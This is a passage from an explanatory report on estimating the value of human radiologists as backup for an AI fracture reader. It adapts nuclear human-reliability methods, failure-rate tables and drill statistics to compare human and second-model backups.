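Many engineers who have to calculate a failure rate start with SPAR-H, a method for estimating human error in nuclear plants. The analyst takes a base rate and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes the task easier or harder. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) gives a base rate of 1 in 1,000 for a simple action, such as pressing a button, and 1 in 100 for diagnosis, which covers all the thinking involved.

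Bridges and colleagues use a version of the multipliers adapted to the chemical industry:

| Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| More than twice the usual time, and over 20 minutes | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Barely adequate time | 10 |
| Inadequate time | Certain failure |
| High stress | 2 |
| Extreme stress | 5 |
| Poor training, or little experience for the task | 10 |
| Missing or misleading display | 20 |

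Take a radiologist who has barely enough time and is under high stress. Starting from 1%, the estimate is 1% × 10 × 2 = 20%. If the radiologist is also out of practice at working without the AI, another factor of 10 gives 200%, which is impossible. SPAR-H has a correction for such cases, where b is the base rate and m is the product of the multipliers:

Error rate = bm / (b(m − 1) + 1)

With b = 0.01 and m = 200, the rate is 67%.

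So a single judgement about training raises the estimate from 20% to 67%. Whaley and colleagues say that training might count as low if people seldom rehearse important skills, which would apply to many users of AI. They also warn against counting one problem twice. If the stress comes only from the lack of time, the 20% estimate should be 10%. The 40% in the hospital example is within this range, but it is higher than nuclear analysts' typical estimates for actions after an accident begins, which run from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000.

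The time a human backup has to respond can matter as much as their skill. Bridges and colleagues cite nuclear data suggesting that control-room staff diagnose a fault correctly 90% of the time if they have at least 10 minutes, and 99% if they have 40.

They also have a formula for practice. It multiplies a lowest possible error rate of 0.08% by a factor that depends on n, the number of times a year that an operator rehearses the response or performs it for real:

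(250 / n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n / 1,000)²

| Practice | Failure rate with no other problems | With barely adequate time |
|---|---|---|
| Once in five years | 5.8% | 58% |
| Once a year | 2.2% | 22% |
| Once a month | 0.5% | 5% |

Since they give no credit above 10%, an operator under time pressure would keep the tenfold credit with monthly practice but lose it with yearly practice. The formula is useful for thinking about drills, but it draws on the consultancy's internal data. It also looks optimistic, because the same paper puts the best observed failure rate for diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm at about 1 in 10.

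### Do these numbers suit work taken back from an AI?

Some human backup work is similar to a plant operator's response to an alarm. An AI outage resembles an alarm because everybody can see it. Staff who take a task back are in much the same position as the operator if the task is short and familiar and the steps are written down.

A silent failure sets off no alarm, so the operator's credit would be zero unless the organisation added an alarm, such as an hourly test scan with a known fracture. The AI's wrong answer can also mislead people. Whaley and colleagues explain that one failure leads to another mainly when a mistaken picture of the situation persists, and they list misleading feedback among the causes. New information from any source can break the link between the failures. In an outage, the AI gives no answer that could mislead the radiologists, so their errors should depend less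 on the AI's failure.

Volume is a bigger difference, because a plant operator responds to one alarm while the people replacing an AI tool may face thousands of cases. SPAR-H was designed for crews who handle one event together. US law also requires nuclear operators to take a yearly test on abnormal procedures, and few people who back up an AI tool take anything similar. A newer method described by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, fits somewhat better because it counts missed detection and poor coordination between teams as separate types of failure.

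The engineers' conditions therefore carry over better than their error rates do. An organisation could reasonably assume no more than 90% coverage unless its own drills support a higher figure, and much less if its staff would be short of time or busy with something else.

### Which inputs matter most

SPAR-H's rule that inadequate time means certain failure gives a simple way to include surge capacity. Let s be the share of cases that people reach in time, and e their error rate on those cases. Then:

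P(human fails) = 1 − s(1 − e)

Suppose that in a crisis the radiologists reach 75% of the scans on which the AI has failed, and get 20% of the ones they reach wrong. They then fail on 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 40% of the scans on which the AI has failed, as before.

The next table shows how much harm the backup removes when one input changes at a time, both in dollars before upkeep and as a share of all harm. With the original inputs, the backup removes $12.1 million of harm, or 60%.

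| Input | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans that arise in crises | $6.1m (60%) | $24.1m (60%) |
| AI failure rate in crises | $6.1m (60%) | $24.1m (60%) |
| Harm of a failure in a crisis | $6.1m (60%) | $24.1m (60%) |
| Radiologists' error rate on crisis scans they reach | $13.6m (68%) | $9.1m (45%) |
| Share of crisis scans they reach in time | $6.1m (30%) | $16.1m (80%)* |

*Raised from 75% to 100%, since it can't double.

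The backup's dollar value depends largely on how often crises occur, how often the AI fails in them and how much harm each failure does. These factors have almost no effect on the share of harm the backup removes, which depends on the radiologists. Performance on ordinary scans hardly affects either the dollar value or the share. Halving the radiologists' failure rate on these scans would save about $1,000.

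This hospital would gain most from improving surge capacity. If its radiologists reached every scan in time with their current accuracy, the backup would prevent another $4 million of harm. Perfect accuracy on the 75% of scans they already reach in time would prevent another $3 million.

The inputs can also depend on each other. The table assumes that if the number of crisis scans doubles, radiologists can still read the same share of them. That might be true if crises of the same size came twice as often. If each crisis were instead twice as large, the same radiologists would read the same number of scans as before. They would still remove $12.1 million of harm, but that would be only 30% of the total.

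Harm is often the hardest input to estimate, so halving and doubling it may also be too narrow a test. If a crisis failure did only 10 times the harm of an ordinary one, the backup would remove 62% of the harm, about the same share as before. But that would be worth $1.3 million, less than the $2 million the backup costs.

### An AI that does better in crises

Suppose instead that the AI reader fails on 0.1% of ordinary scans but only 0.05% of crisis scans, perhaps because its makers trained it heavily on major accidents and gave it well-protected servers. It then fails on 990 ordinary scans and 5 crisis scans. The radiologists, who are as good as before, catch 973 of these 995 failures, or 98%.

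The backup now removes 1,270 of 1,490 units of harm, or 85%, and about three-quarters of that reduction comes from ordinary days. By either measure, it looks much better than the backup in the original example. But it removes only $127,000 of harm over the million scans, so spending $2 million, or even $200,000, on its upkeep over those scans would be a waste.

With the other inputs unchanged, a $2 million backup pays for itself once the AI fails on more than about 3.2% of crisis scans. The failure rate has to include outages and emergency withdrawals as well as wrong answers. Even a model that reads crash injuries very accurately could exceed 3.2% if the hospital had a 1 in 20 chance of losing it during a crisis.

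### A second AI provider, or people, or both

The same method works for a second AI provider. The hospital needs to know how often the second model fails when the first has failed. Rausand points out that the beta factor can be read as a conditional probability of this kind, so the hospital can estimate it by logging the first model's failures and counting how many the second shared.

A tenth is a reasonable guess for outages. Jones gives that as the typical share of failures with a common cause, and ChatGPT was down for between 4% and 12% of Claude's downtime in the quarter that included the outages of 3 September 2026. Wrong answers are more of a problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. So suppose that the second model fails on 10% of the first's ordinary failures and 50% of its crisis failures, and that the contract and testing cost $300,000.

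The second model removes $10.1 million of harm, compared with $12.1 million for the radiologists. After costs, the model is worth $9.8 million and the radiologists $10.1 million, so the difference is small. This result depends on the invented assumption that the second model shares 50% of the first's crisis failures. If it shared less than about 48%, it would be worth more than the radiologists.

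Whether to have both depends on whether people catch the failures that the second model misses. In this example the radiologists fail on 40% of the first model's crisis failures on average, but that average could hide very different patterns:

| Radiologists' failure rate when both models fail | When only the first fails | Harm removed by having both | Worth after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | $19.1m | $16.8m |
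| 40% | 40% | $16.1m | $13.8m |
| 70% | 10% | $13.1m | $10.8m |
| 80% | 0% | $12.1m | $9.8m |

In the last row, the second model catches only failures that the radiologists would have caught anyway, so the hospital would do better with the radiologists alone. Having both is worth the cost as long as the radiologists fail on less than about 77% of the crisis scans that both models get wrong.

The table leaves out two ways a second model can help the radiologists. In an outage, it can take over part of the work. If it handled half of the 2,000 crisis scans, the radiologists, who have time for 1,500, could read the other 1,000. They would then fail on 20% of those, and the two backups together would remove $18.1 million of harm. In a silent failure, a disagreement between the models can prompt a radiologist to look at the scan.

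People add much less if the second model is very different from the first. If it shared only 10% of the first model's failures, even in crises, it would remove $18.1 million by itself. Adding the radiologists would remove another $1.2 million at a cost of $2 million. This may be the case for a hospital that mostly fears outages, but probably not for one that mostly fears wrong answers.

A third model is unlikely to make much difference. Jones notes that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little, and recommends units from different makers that use different technologies and share no control, power or location.

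### Replacing the invented numbers

To estimate what a human backup is worth, an organisation needs to start with a log of the AI's failures. Each entry should record the exact time, the conditions, whether the failure was an outage or a wrong answer, who took over, how long they took and what harm followed. The organisation also has to count all the cases that arose in each condition, so that it can calculate failure rates. Analysts shouldn't look only for simultaneous failures. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in the same room, where damp air can make them fail one by one over a long period.

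Even a long log may contain little evidence about crises. If two thousand failures all happened in three crises, the hospital has data on only three events. Timed drills without the AI can provide some of the missing evidence.

Bridges and colleagues report 98 such drills at three companies in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. A supervisor or engineer gave an operator a card describing an alarm, usually with little warning, and timed the response. Each drill took about 15 minutes of staff time. Operators had 10 to 30 minutes to respond and took between 2 and 7 minutes on average, and nobody failed.

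That is encouraging, but each alarm had only 5 to 12 drills. A run of successes rules out only fairly high failure rates:

| Drills without a failure | Highest failure rate that remains plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 98 | 3% |

The 3% applies only if the operators and alarms are similar enough to pool. The three companies believed they were, and that testing 5% to 10% of the combinations of operator and task might be enough. The drills also didn't test whether operators would notice the alarm, and Bridges and colleagues accept that the results may need adjusting for the stress of a real event.

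A hospital would need larger drills because its radiologists' failure rate is far from zero. It would have to test them on about 100 crisis-type scans before and another 100 after to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%. The radiologists should read the scans at the pace of a real emergency, and any scans they don't reach in time should count as failures.

Near misses are the other source. If a radiologist notices that the AI has stopped marking fractures and nobody comes to harm, the hospital should record it, because public accounts of disasters leave out successful takeovers. Bridges and colleagues think a site probably needs more than 15 near-miss reports for every harmful event before it can rely on near-miss reports alone. A hospital with two harmful failures a year would need more than 30.

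Chambers has seen companies get such estimates wrong by making optimistic claims about their operators, borrowing error rates from unrelated settings and doing the analysis at a desk, without finding out how people actually did the work. He also warns that working on the estimate can distract engineers from finding ways to prevent the error.

The estimate often doesn't have to be precise. If a hospital knew only that its radiologists fail on 40% to 60% of crisis scans, it would value the backup at between $6.1 million and $10.1 million, and would keep it in either case. It should focus on estimating the inputs that could reverse the decision, which in this example are the AI's failure rate in crises and the harm those failures do.
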